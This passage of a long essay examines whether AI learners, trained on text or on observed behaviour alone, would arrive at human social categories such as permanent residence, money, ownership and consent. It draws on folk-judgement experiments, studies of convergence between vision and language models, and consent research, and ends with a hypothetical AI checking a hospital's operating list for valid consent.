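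Learners can also divide their observations by time. Wentworth and Lorell expect a natural latent wherever one part of a system's state lasts while the rest keeps changing unpredictably. A woman's residence status is the same in January and December, though her whereabouts change every day. But a learner that compared trade in India in October and December 2016 would not find that the old 500-rupee note could buy things in both months.

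Wentworth and Lorell state that their result makes translation possible in principle, but that the learners must still work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. This could take a lot of work. If Bob's latent takes a thousand different values, there are 2^1000 ways to sort them into *resident* and *not resident*, and the theorem guarantees only that at least one of these sortings is nearly right. If Bob kept his latent in encrypted form, it would still determine who was a resident, but nobody without the key could read off the answer.

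### What no single record shows

Some legal categories depend on a combination of facts. An overstayer is someone whose visa has expired and who is still in the country. Suppose that half of all visas have expired, that half of all visitors are still in the country, and that the two facts are unrelated. The visa register alone then leaves half a bit of uncertainty about whether a given person is an overstayer, and so do her landlord's records alone. These errors add up to one bit, which is more than the initial uncertainty of 0.81 bits, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Two learners could even predict the register and the landlord's records perfectly without having the concept, since the two sets of records are unrelated and there is no agreement between them to explain.

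The concept *overstayer* would become natural once the authorities acted on it. If police lists, airline databases and court files all recorded overstayers, a learner could find the category in any of them, as it could find residents in the three offices' files. Wentworth accepted a version of this point, that influential agents can make an unnatural concept natural by using it. Learners might therefore converge on a social concept only after an institution had started to enforce it.

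Fuzzier concepts are harder still. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's paper suggested using the first theorem deliberately. A human whose concept is redundant could send out an AI whose latent mediates, let it gather the observations, and then use its latent to work out the value of whatever the human cares about. But the reader added that people often care about things that typical sensors do not come close to settling. An immigration officer, for example, wants to know whether a couple married for love or for a residence permit. The joint lease, the wedding photographs and the shared bank account may look the same in either case, since a couple who married for the permit will have tried to make them look genuine. The officer's concept is then not redundant over anything she can see, so the second theorem does not guarantee that another learner's latent would contain it.

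If the commenter who traced justice to people's social instincts was right, justice may be in a worse position than love, because two learners could predict every protest and verdict and still not share a view of which verdicts were just. Nobody can tell from the theorems alone which institutions meet the conditions. For permanent residence, someone would have to find out how often the files are wrong and where the mistakes come from.

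## What people and trained models do with social categories

To check whether a machine has recovered a human category, we first have to know what that category is. Philosophers who disagree about money have mostly relied on their own judgements about cases, such as the bill that falls through the floorboards. *Money on My Mind* (Guala, Noyes and Keil, 2025) reports four experiments that asked ordinary people instead. The experiments ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, with about 200 participants in each group.

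### Cigarettes after the collapse

In the first experiment, 195 people read about "post-America", a society living in the rubble after a virus has destroyed the government, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury. Its people trade cigarettes for goods, count prices in cigarettes and expect cigarettes to stay valuable. Later they switch to shells. (Some participants read a version in which the shells came first.) Participants looked at pictures of a dollar bill, a cigarette and a shell, and rated three statements about each from 1 (totally disagree) to 6 (totally agree). Their average ratings were:

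| Object | "This is money" | "This counts as money in post-America" | "This was created for the purpose of being money" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes or shells while people trade them | 4.48 | 5.61 | 2.10 |
| Cigarettes or shells while people don't | 1.62 | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Old dollar bills | 3.75 | 1.57 | 5.12 |

Most participants called a cigarette or a shell money while post-Americans traded it, but not otherwise. The average rating for the dollar bills is close to the middle of the scale, but few participants chose a middle rating; 37 per cent chose 6 and 28 per cent chose 1. Participants understood the story, since they firmly denied that the bills still counted as money in post-America. Many evidently thought that a thing can be money without counting as money in the society around it.

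Participants who accepted the old bills as money were less likely to say that the cigarettes or shells in use were money (58 per cent) than participants who denied that the old bills were money (94 per cent).

To rule out the possibility that Americans are just used to calling dollar bills money, Guala and colleagues told 206 people about an invented island whose inhabitants trade X-shaped pieces of metal and have something called "kayan". After a change of regime, the islanders trade shells instead. Participants rated the shells 4.32 as kayan and the old metal crosses 3.68, and they were split over the crosses as in the first experiment. Across the two experiments, roughly 40 per cent of people went only by what an object does now, 30 per cent also accepted objects that somebody had made to be money, and 25 per cent accepted only those. Economics education, politics, age and income did not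 predict how people answered.

The invented word may be ambiguous. A reader could take "kayan" to be the islanders' name for the metal crosses, as "dollar" is a name for one currency, and then the crosses would still be kayan after the islanders stopped trading them. In line with this reading, participants rated the crosses higher on "counts as kayan now" (2.71) than others had rated the dollar bills on the matching statement (1.57). But the same split appeared with the plain word "money", so the ambiguity can't explain the whole split.

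Thomasson argues that a community cannot be wrong about the conditions it accepts as sufficient for being money. More than half of these participants treated being made as money as sufficient, but about 40 per cent did not. When people divide like this, the community as a whole accepts no condition, so her principle does not settle whether a withdrawn banknote is money. A learner asked whether India's withdrawn 500-rupee notes are money has no single human answer to match.

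### Recognised, used or made

The first two experiments could not show whether people called the cigarettes money because post-Americans used them in trade or because post-Americans recognised them as money. Searle's theory emphasises recognition, while Guala himself holds that money is whatever does the job of money. Recognition and use do not always go together, since Europeans recognise one-cent coins as money but seldom spend them, and prisoners have traded packets of ramen without any official recognition.

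In the third experiment, 198 people judged eight objects that covered every combination of three features. People had or had not made the object as a means of payment, they did or did not trade it now, and local norms and the government did or did not make it a means of payment. One of the objects was a 500-dollar bill from the 1930s that, in the story, survives only in museums. The average ratings, again from 1 to 6, were:

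| Features the object has | Rating as money |
|---|---|
| Made as money only | 3.07 |
| Used in trade only | 3.17 |
| Recognised only | 3.86 |
| Made as money and used in trade | 4.17 |
| Made as money and recognised | 5.09 |
| Used in trade and recognised | 5.15 |

Across all eight objects, recognition added about 2.0 points to the rating, use added 1.2 and original purpose added 1.1. No single feature was necessary, because objects with any two of them scored above the midpoint. Recognition was the only feature that was enough on its own, and objects with only recognition scored just above the midpoint.

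Here too the averages combine people who disagree. A statistical analysis found two types of participant. About 42 per cent of the sample treated being used in trade as enough to make something money, and the other 58 per cent did not.

The results seem to count against Guala's functional view, but only if ordinary judgements are a guide to what money is. Guala and colleagues leave that open. Ordinary judgements would determine what counts as money if money exists because people classify things as money, but they could be badly wrong if people can keep a currency going without understanding how they do it. The experiment also described recognition as a combination of local norms and government rules, so the results don't show whether participants were deferring to their neighbours or to the state.

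A learner that only watched behaviour would see the trade in ramen but might never see the recognition. It would then have the same concept as the 42 per cent and would classify the prison case differently from most people. It would still track a real regularity that economists use.

### Paper and green

In the last experiment, people listed three properties of money. They most often said that it is a medium of exchange (75 mentions), made of paper (68), valuable (55) and green (54). Among the twenty most frequent properties, people mentioned material ones 38 per cent more often than social ones such as being a unit of account.

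Other participants then judged whether a dollar bill has each property *because* it is money. 96 per cent agreed that it is a medium of exchange because it is money, but only 61 per cent agreed that it is green because it is money. When asked why a bill has each property, they mostly attributed the social properties to the community's current rules and practices, and the material ones to decisions by whoever created it. This may be why people disagree about old bills, since a bill's look depends on someone having made it to be money, while its purchasing power depends on people accepting it now.

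The features people mention most often are therefore not the ones they think matter most. A learner that relied on how often words occur together would connect money with paper and green about as strongly as with exchange. It would need other evidence to learn which of these features money could lose and still be money.

The last experiment repeated the first, but only about 16 per cent of people went by original purpose alone, so the shares are rough estimates. The participants were workers on one website, who tend to be younger, more liberal and less religious than Americans in general. Guala and colleagues also suspect that people who grew up without cash might answer differently.

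### Pictures and captions

People disagree about whether some things count as money. Researchers have studied whether separately trained models agree with one another, but mostly using photographs.

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation, which we can picture as a point in space. Inputs the network treats as alike lie close together. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text. To test it, they gave photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and compared how the two kinds of model arranged the same items.

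One way to compare them is neighbour overlap. For each photograph *i*, list the ten photographs nearest to it in the vision model, N_A(*i*). Then list the ten captions nearest to its own caption in the language model, N_B(*i*). The score is the average share of the two lists that match:

overlap = average over *i* of |N_A(*i*) ∩ N_B(*i*)| / 10

With 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, two unrelated models would score 10/1,023, or about 1 per cent.

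Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items at once. The most common, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes the similarity between every pair of items in one model and checks how closely the full table matches the other model's. These measures can give different results from those that compare only nearest neighbours. Suppose a wedding photograph is at distance 1 from a christening and 2 from a court hearing in one model, but at distances 1 and 20 in the other. The christening is the wedding's nearest neighbour in both models, so the neighbours match perfectly even though the distances differ.

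Huh and colleagues found that more capable models matched each other more closely, and many researchers took up the idea. In February 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of this trend came from how the match was measured.

### Shuffling the captions

Larger models can look more alike for two reasons unrelated to what they have learned. First, a larger model represents each item with more numbers, and CKA between two sets of random numbers rises with the ratio of numbers per item to the number of items. In this test, the ratio ran as high as eight to one. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so a model with more layers has more chances of a good match.

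Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling. They paired the photographs with the wrong captions at random, repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, and did this many times. The score that shuffled pairs reach or exceed only 5 per cent of the time becomes the threshold τ, and the calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the observed score is below τ

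In an invented example, a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.42. The large model's raw score is a quarter higher, but both calibrated scores are about 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models do converge, but only on which things are near which, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They found the same pattern with video. The language models were from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, released in 2022 and 2023, so the figures do not describe today's systems.

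### Trees and distances

Gröger and colleagues had compared neighbours at short range with distances over the whole arrangement, so their contrast changed both the scale and the kind of relation being compared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated the two. To find out which items are connected over the whole arrangement, the researchers drew, for each model, the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items into a single tree, then counted the links that each pair of models' trees shared. After calibration, the trees matched better than chance for all 204 pairs of models, and the match generally improved with model size, as it did for neighbours.

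They then asked for agreement about distances as well. Each shared link received a weight of

exp(−|log of the ratio between the two models' distances| / τ)

where this τ sets how strict the test is. At a τ of 1, two models that differ by 10 per cent over a distance keep 91 per cent of the credit for that link. At 0.1 they keep 39 per cent, and at 0.01 almost nothing. Over the actual models, neighbour overlap kept 86 per cent of its original score at the first setting, 39 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. The trees fell about as fast. You and colleagues concluded that models agree on which items are related, near and far, but much less on how far apart the items are.

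Shi, Han and colleagues (October 2026) dispute parts of both papers in *From Plato to Aristotle*. The shortest tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88 per cent of those shared by two trees in the pairs they studied, so the tree measure mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that these links matched better in larger models.

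Shi and colleagues object to the shuffling in Gröger and colleagues' calibration. The threshold tends to follow the layers with the highest chance score, which need not be the layers that match best. If the highest chance score grows faster with model size than the best match does, calibration can remove or reverse a trend in unchanged representations. In the LLaMA family, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold, the correlation barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families they tried. They regard convergence over the whole arrangement as an open question.

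Their own results are fragile too. They tested only three sizes of LLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Preparing the numbers slightly differently reversed the trends for CKA and for neighbour overlap in one family. So far, the only result on convergence that seems to survive reasonable changes in method is that matched pictures and captions share more neighbours than they would by chance.

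### Ten neighbours among 16,384

Neighbour overlap is most directly relevant to categories. If two models place the same cases close together, a category that covers a group of neighbouring cases in one model should cover roughly the same group in the other. How useful this is depends on how small the groups are.

In another 2026 paper, Sophia Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour overlap falls sharply when the test set grows and the number of neighbours stays the same. Shi and colleagues measured this with photographs of everyday scenes, and the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours between vision and language models fell from 9.1 per cent with 256 photographs to 0.85 per cent with 16,384. They attribute the fall at least partly to a change of scale. The ten nearest of 256 photographs might all be weddings, while the ten nearest of 16,384 might be outdoor weddings with a marquee. When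 they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the test set, the overlap stayed about the same.

The match expected by chance falls even faster, from 3.9 per cent to 0.06 per cent. The match on the larger set is therefore worse in absolute terms but about fourteen times chance, compared with a little over twice chance on the smaller set. The models still agree to some extent at the finer scale, but they differ on most near neighbours.

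Many social categories have to be compared at the finer scale. A wedding is easy to tell from a funeral, but a legal marriage and an unregistered ceremony can look identical in photographs and nearly identical in captions, even though the difference affects who inherits property. A thousand pictures from Wikipedia cannot test whether two models distinguish legal marriages from unregistered ceremonies in the same way.

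Overlap fell by different amounts for different pairs of models as the test set grew. Copies of one small language model, trained the same way from different random starting points, kept almost the same overlap. Pairs of different vision models lost some, and vision models paired with language models lost the most. One possible explanation is that fine agreement comes largely from shared training and only coarse agreement comes from the world.

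Shi and colleagues also trained thousands of very simple networks to see when two runs agree. Among networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, none of the 48 pairs of runs trained without a constraint on the weights agreed on neighbours or distances, however many examples they trained on. With a small, standard penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. Both sets of runs used data from the same source, so the difference came from how the researchers trained them. That supports part of the objection in *Abstractions are not Natural*, that learners converge because they resemble one another.

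Different training goals can have the same effect. In a small mathematical model, two learners with different objectives agreed exactly on the order of distances among eight test items, but only with about 17 billion examples (2³⁴). In real image networks trained with the same two objectives on 500,000 pictures, none of 64 pairs agreed closely enough even on neighbours.

### The iron sword and the shared tent

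Ownership is harder to see in a photograph than a wedding, since a picture of a woman digging does not show whose spade she has. In *Who Owns That?* (September 2026), Xiao, Wu and colleagues tested language models on ownership directly, using 42 short stories in which two to four people have some claim to the same thing. In one, a craftsman forges a sword from another person's iron, and in another, a couple who shared a tent separate. Respondents divided 100 points among the claimants according to how strongly the thing belonged to each. The researchers told them to judge from the facts given and not to rely on legal precedents.

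The study collected answers from 108 people in China and from 24 language model configurations, with five answers per configuration for each story. The similarity between two answers is one minus the share of points that would have to move to make them identical. If one person splits the points 70 to 30 and another splits them 50 to 50, 20 of the 100 points would have to move, so the similarity is 0.80.

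| Comparison | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 0.70 |
| A person with a model | 0.70 |
| One model with another | 0.83 |

A model's answers were thus about as close to a person's as another person's would be, but a model can reach that level of similarity without recovering the human concept. In the story of the tent, people formed two groups, one centred on 51 points for the partner who bought it and the other on 100, while the models centred on 70. Suppose for simplicity that the two groups were equal in size and everyone gave exactly their group's central answer. Two people picked at random would agree half the time and differ by 49 points the other half, for an average similarity of 0.755. A model that always gave 70 would differ by 19 points from one group and 30 from the other, and would also score 0.755, as would a model that always gave any other number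 from 51 to 100. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a model that agrees with one group from a model that gives an answer hardly anyone gave.

For this reason Xiao and colleagues also looked at how the answers clustered. They found one shared judgement among the people in 18 of the 42 stories, and among the models in 28. People formed separate camps in 14 stories and models in only 5. In the remaining stories the answers were scattered. Three stories show what could happen:

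| Story | People's answers centred on | Models' answers centred on |
|---|---|---|
| Iron sword: points to the maker | 14 and 70 (two groups) | 70 |
| Shared tent: points to the buyer | 51 and 100 (two groups) | 70 |
| Amber that one person uncovers, a wave takes and another person picks up: points to the second finder | 100 | 40 and 70 (two groups) |

The models agreed with most people about the sword, and the minority view was missing from their answers. They disagreed with one another about the amber, although people largely agreed about it.

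Models also divided ownership more evenly within a single answer. On a scale where 0 gives everything to one claimant and 1 is an equal split, people averaged 0.51 and models 0.79. For two claimants, an 89 to 11 split scores about 0.50 and a 76 to 24 split about 0.79. Dividing ownership within each answer is a poor way to represent disagreement between people. If half a village thinks a tent belongs to one woman and the other half thinks she owns it jointly with others, nobody in the village thinks that 70 per cent of it is hers.

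The averages in the money experiments would mislead a learner in the same way. A model that learned to give the mean rating would rate an old dollar bill 3.75, even though two thirds of participants chose one end of the scale or the other.

### Gold, recognition and a robot

Changing the details of a story shifted people's and models' answers by different amounts, and sometimes in different directions. For example, when the material was gold instead of grass, people gave the maker 43 fewer points, while models gave 21 fewer.

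In another set of stories, someone holds a thing that used to belong to another person, and the stories vary in whether others publicly treat the new holder as the owner. When others did, models gave the new holder 16 more points, and people gave 4 fewer. The people's result differs from the American experiments on money, in which recognition mattered more than anything else. The people in China seem to have cared more about the earlier owner's claim than about what the neighbours had come to accept. This may be because a banknote is worth only what others will give for it, while a tool such as a bicycle still works when stolen. The two countries may also differ.

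Models also gave the person who looked after a companion robot more ownership of it than people did. People gave the carer 11 more points for a plant than for the robot, while models gave 4 fewer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the robot as more alive than the plant, though they describe this comparison as exploratory.

None of these comparisons isolates a cause, because the stories differ in several respects. A grass rabbit and a gold necklace differ in beauty and in the skill needed to make them, as well as in the price of the material. The participants all came from China, whereas the models came from several developers and were presumably trained on text from many countries. A gap between the models and these participants might therefore reflect a difference between Chinese opinion and the average opinion in that text. Xiao and colleagues also tested only the models'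 default answers. They did not test what the models could say if asked for a minority view, or whether an agent would ask permission before borrowing the tent.

The stories also make the model's task easier. Each one says who found the thing, who made it and who looked after it, so the model gets the facts that matter for ownership already sorted into the right roles. Someone watching the beach would have to work out those roles from seeing a person bend down, a wave, and another person walk off with a stone.

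### Text that already names the categories

People had written a great deal about ownership, marriage and money before anyone trained a language model. A model that predicts such text well has to learn how people use those words. If two models trained on largely the same writing agree about who owns the amber, they may agree only because of that shared writing, whether or not it is right. In Millikan's terms, their agreement would make them members of a historical kind. It would give us no reason to think that a learner without the text would reach the same conclusion.

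Text-trained models would probably agree with one another about ownership whether or not behaviour alone is enough for a learner to find that category. If the probability of agreement is 95 per cent in both cases, seeing them agree multiplies the odds that behaviour is enough by 0.95/0.95, which is 1, so the odds do not change. But if learners that had never seen any text would agree 80 per cent of the time when behaviour is enough and 10 per cent of the time when it is not, seeing them agree would multiply the odds by eight.

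The vision models are a partial exception. Some learned from captions or labels that people had attached to pictures, but two families, MAE and DINOv2, learned from the pictures alone. You and colleagues found that all 204 pairs of vision and language models matched better than chance, including the pairs with MAE and DINOv2. So captions in training cannot explain all of the agreement, and some of it must come from what is in the pictures. But people chose what to photograph, and the language model in each pair had learned entirely from text. The pictures also contain mostly the visible parts of society, such as the dress and the cake.

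Deleting every sentence that mentions owning, property or theft would be a poor way to remove the confound, because the rest of the language is full of references to ownership. People write that she took *her* spade, that he *lent* it, that they *gave it back*. A model could rebuild much of the concept from possessive pronouns.

A model that learns about ownership from text may still have the concept. Text also records what people do, in court reports, novels and complaints about neighbours, and a model might learn from these accounts as well as from the word "ownership". Human children also learn their categories partly from what adults say, and nobody concludes that they grow up without the concept of property. If the goal is only for an AI agent to understand the instruction not to steal, learning from text may be the best method available. Learning from human text is a confound when someone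 cites agreement between language models as evidence that social categories are natural abstractions.

### A village without words

A test that avoided the confound would need learners that have never seen human language. Cameras or sensors could record only the positions of people and objects in a village for several years. The log should have no column for "borrowed" or "returned", because that would supply the category the learners are meant to recover.

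1. Train several learners of different designs, with different training goals, to predict what will happen next in the log. Give each one records from a different set of villages.
2. Ask the villagers, separately, who owns each tool. Keep the answers away from the learners.
3. Look inside each learner for a quantity that matches the villagers' answers. As a control, assign owners to tools at random and repeat the whole search, as Gröger and colleagues did with captions, because a search through many layers will turn up some match by luck.
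4. Score the learners only on cases where the owner and the holder are different people.
5. Compare the learners with one another on the same cases.

The fourth step matters most. Suppose the log contains 1,000 occasions on which someone has a tool. The person owns the tool on 900 of them and has borrowed it on the other 100. Two learners that track only who is holding what will always agree with each other. They will agree with the villagers about ownership 90 per cent of the time, but never when a tool is on loan.

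Ownership leaves traces in behaviour that such a learner could find. A borrowed spade tends to return to the same shed. If the borrower breaks it, he usually gives something to one particular person. After a sale, the spade stops returning to the old shed, and when an owner dies, it tends to go to her children. A learner could predict all of this by recording one name for each tool in addition to its current holder's. If several learners did so independently, and the name was the owner's, that would be strong evidence that behaviour is enough to recover ownership.

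The test could also fail in an informative way. The learners might converge on grouping tools by shed instead of by owner, which would work equally well until two families shared a shed. Or a learner might find ownership of tools but miss ownership of land, because land is never carried back to its owner.

Xiao and colleagues cite robotic systems that learn which objects belong to whom and what the robot is allowed to do with them, and others that infer an owner by combining a statistical model with questions to the user. Because the category of ownership is built into these systems, they can show how well a machine identifies owners, but not whether it would arrive at the category without being given it. The simulations in which traders learned to barter had the same limitation, since their designers had already made each trader's goods secure.

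### Changing the rule

An easier test would use existing language models. It would show whether a model has learned what keeps a category's properties together or only that they occur together, but not that a learner could find the categories without text.

The test material could describe an invented country and use an invented word, as in the story of kayan, so that the model could not answer from memory. The model would read about the country's rules and customs, learn that the government has changed one rule, and predict what else will change. The withdrawn 500-rupee note is a good pattern to follow, because it lost some of its properties at different times and kept others. A model that treated all the properties of money as one bundle would predict that they all change together or that none do.

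The example of permanent residents who had to swim 100 metres underwater would make a more precise question, because the answer is a number. After the legislature dropped the requirement, a model that had learned only that residents can make the swim would predict no change in the share who can. A model that treated the rule as keeping residents able to swim would predict an immediate fall to the share in the general population. The right answer is in between, and a model can reach it only if it has learned that the rule selected who became a resident and had no effect on them afterwards.

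## Theft, consent and harm as test cases

Few people will ever give an AI agent instructions about permanent residents, but many will tell one not to steal, act without consent or cause harm. Rules determine part of what counts as theft, consent or harm, and causes determine the rest.

### Wild mushrooms

Under England's Theft Act 1968, a thief is someone who dishonestly appropriates property belonging to another, intending to deprive the other of it permanently. Applying the words "belonging to another" requires the whole law of property, parts of which vary from place to place. The Act also makes exceptions, such as that someone who picks wild mushrooms on another person's land does not steal them unless she picks them to sell or for some other commercial purpose. A cook who gathers a basket for his restaurant may therefore be a thief, even though a family that gathers the same basket for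 supper is not. An agent could not tell the cook from the family by what happened in the wood, even if it had watched a thousand people picking mushrooms. It could if it had read the Act, but it would have to learn new rules to do the same in another country.

Taking things without permission is a more stable category. The person who had the thing no longer has it, and she usually misses it, looks for it and locks up what she has left. Changing the law would not remove these effects, so a learner that had only watched behaviour could expect them in a society it had never seen. But they don't coincide with theft. A customs officer who confiscates a suitcase of undeclared cigarettes causes most of them without stealing, while a shop assistant who steals £5 a week from a till that nobody counts causes almost none of them.

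Neither reading nor watching shows directly what the taker believed. Under the Act, a man who takes two eggs from his neighbour's kitchen is not dishonest if he believes she would have agreed had she known. The eggs are gone whatever he believed, so a learner would have to infer his belief from other evidence, such as a note on the table or her having let him take eggs before. An agent would also carry its mistakes about ownership into its judgments about theft, like the models that divided a tent between two people, which few of the people asked would have done.

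Whether an act is theft depends on consent as well as property. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) quotes the legal theorist Heidi Hurd's remark that consent turns "a theft into a gift".

### What a patient changes by saying yes

Except in emergencies, a surgeon who operates without a patient's consent commits battery, even if the operation succeeds. Like Searle's status functions, consent gives the surgeon a permission that neither his skill nor the patient's need could give him. Pozen and Levinson (2026) describe consent as playing this role throughout American law, where it separates neighbourliness from trespass. A learner could get all of this by reading, including the rules for who can give consent, when a surgeon can do without it, and what cancels it.

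But a patient also consents by making up her mind, and that decision has ordinary causes and effects. She decides partly because of what the surgeon tells her. If he has misled her about the price, the bill will surprise her and she may dispute it. A learner with records of their conversations and her complaints could infer a good deal about what she had understood. A learner with only the signed forms would acquire the concept *signed*, which may be the concept the hospital's booking clerks use.

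People also go along with things they may not want. In two laboratory studies, Sommers and Bohns (2019, *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*) made a highly intrusive request to 209 people. The Scholars Strategy Network's profile *Roseanna Sommers* reports that almost all the people in her experiments handed over their phones for a search, but far fewer people in a separate sample thought such a search reasonable. A learner that treated compliance as willingness would conclude that nearly everyone was happy to hand over a phone.

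### Marvin's ankle and Sophia's bunion

According to Sommers, it is settled law that a patient who agrees because the surgeon has lied has not validly consented. She tested whether ordinary Americans agree. In one story, Marvin is considering elective ankle surgery and would refuse it if he had to pay for it. His doctor knows that the insurance won't pay but says that it will, and Marvin says yes. Ninety-seven people rated whether he had consented, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very much). The average was 66.6, and 35 per cent gave the maximum. Sommers found similar results for police searches, medical research and the sale of a house with termites.

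In another experiment, 101 people read one of two versions of a story about Sophia, who is about to have surgery on her left ankle. Her surgeon offers to fix a bunion on her other foot while she is unconscious, and she wants this only if her insurance will pay. In one version he falsely says it will, and she agrees. In the other he truthfully says it won't, she refuses, and he fixes the bunion anyway.

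| Average answer | He lied and she agreed | She refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia consented (0–100) | 42.1 | 7.7 |
| He deserves punishment for operating against her wishes (1–7) | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| He committed battery (0–100) | 51.7 | 69.3 |
| Share who would vote for battery as jurors | 60% | 69% |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. People therefore thought the surgeon had obtained some real permission by lying. Sommers concludes that most laypeople think consent is compatible with fraud, which fits Marvin's case better than Sophia's. The surgeons told the same lie, but Sophia's average is below the midpoint and most people would have found her surgeon liable.

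People also disagreed more than the averages show. The standard deviation was about 40 for Marvin and 43 for the deceived Sophia. It would be 29 if answers were spread evenly along the scale and 50 if half were at each end, so many people must have taken opposite sides.

Study participants didn't count every "yes" as consent. In two stories about sex, the average consent rating was 75.7 when a man had lied about being married and 31.4 when he had threatened to reveal the woman's secret. *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, by Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, found that people were less likely to accept consent from someone who lacked the capacity to decide autonomously. Having the capacity but failing to use it did not have this effect.

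Some lies did defeat consent in the last of Sommers's experiments, in which 604 people each read one of three stories. In one story, Brett lets a professor examine him in front of medical students because he wants to help them learn. The professor either lies about whether the students will learn anything new, or says he will examine Brett's abdomen but examines his ears instead. People thought the lie about learning mattered more to Brett, but that he consented less when the professor lied about what he would examine. Their judgments of consent seem to depend on whether the professor did what Brett agreed to, even if Brett agreed for a false reason.

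Sommers points out that this resembles an old common-law distinction between fraud about the act itself ("fraud in the factum") and fraud about the reasons for agreeing to it ("fraud in the inducement"). Critics complain that nobody has a principled way to decide what belongs to the act. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) makes a related point about the psychology, that researchers need a measure of what is essential to an act that does not rely on judgements of consent. Without such a measure, a learner would know that essential lies defeat consent but not which lies are essential.

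### The camera and the bicycle

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, gave another of these three stories to eight language models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. A customer wants reward points for a trip and doesn't care what he buys. The clerk either sells him a camera while calling it a bicycle, or falsely tells him that the purchase will earn points. Each model played 202 invented people, and each session saw only one version, so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit the other. These are the average ratings from 1 to 7:

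| | Lie about the product | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, according to people | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Consent, according to models | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| How much the lie mattered, according to people | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| How much the lie mattered, according to models | 5.00 | 6.41 |

Seven of the eight models, like the people, attributed more consent when the lie was about the points. Arbel concludes that the models learned this from how people reason about consent and not from legal doctrine, which he thinks predicts the opposite. But if Sommers is right that the lay pattern resembles a doctrine, a model could have learned it from law books. Her article, which had been public for five years, could also have been in the training data. Arbel calculates that seven out of eight is unlikely to be chance, but his test assumes that the models are independent, and they presumably learned from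 much of the same text.

The models also gave far lower consent ratings than people did. Arbel speculates that developers' later training makes models strict about consent. The models ranked the two lies in the same order as lay people, but their ratings were closer to the legal rule, under which neither customer consented. A correlation would not reveal this difference, because ratings that are all exactly two points below people's still have a correlation of 1 with them. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes earlier research in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. Even with that correlation, GPT-3.5 could still have been much stricter or much more lenient than people.

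A fixed adjustment can't correct for the gap either, because its direction varies. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight psychology experiments on four older models and found that the models tended to exaggerate human effects, whereas in Arbel's models this effect was about a third of its size in humans.

He also used a story from Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*. A company promises a customer that there are no fees, but the small print allows a fee of $2.99 per payment. Laypeople saw more consent to the fee than legally trained people did. Overall, five of the eight models were closer to the laypeople and three to the legally trained people, a split that could easily be chance.

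### Approving an operating list

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to check that every patient on its operating list has consented. All 1,000 patients have signed a form, and the system has full records of what everyone said to them.

| What happened before the patient signed | Patients | Lay category | Legal category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody lied to or threatened the patient | 971 | Approve | Approve |
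| The surgeon lied about the cost | 20 | Approve | Stop |
| The surgeon lied about which operation it was | 5 | Stop | Stop |
| A relative threatened the patient | 4 | Stop | Stop |

A system with the lay category approves 20 operations that the legal rule forbids, but it still agrees with the hospital's lawyers on 98 per cent of the patients. If the lawyers checked 50 cases at random, they would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none of the 20.

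A system with the legal category of consent gives the right answer here but can make mistakes elsewhere. If a nurse writes that Marvin "consented to the surgery", the system may infer that nobody lied to him, although many people would write the same thing even if they knew about the lie. The system may also overestimate how many deceived people complain. Sommers suggests that people who agree because of a lie may not complain, because they think they have given up their rights.

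A system that blends the two categories can fail in a different way. If it learned the average lay rating and approved everything above 50, it would approve Marvin's operation and stop Sophia's, though both surgeons told the same lie. If it treated a rating of 66.6 as partial consent, it might weigh that against the benefits and operate when the benefits were large. But the hospital wanted to know whether it had permission, which is a yes-or-no question. A better system would keep the categories separate, using the legal one for the list and the lay one for the nurse's statement.

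### The schoolmasters of Gloucester

An infected wound harms a patient whatever anyone thinks about it, and a learner can discover this by watching what happens to patients. Sommers's participants seem to have judged consent separately from such harm. They rated Marvin's consent at 68.1 when the operation caused no infection and 71.1 when it did, though the groups were small.

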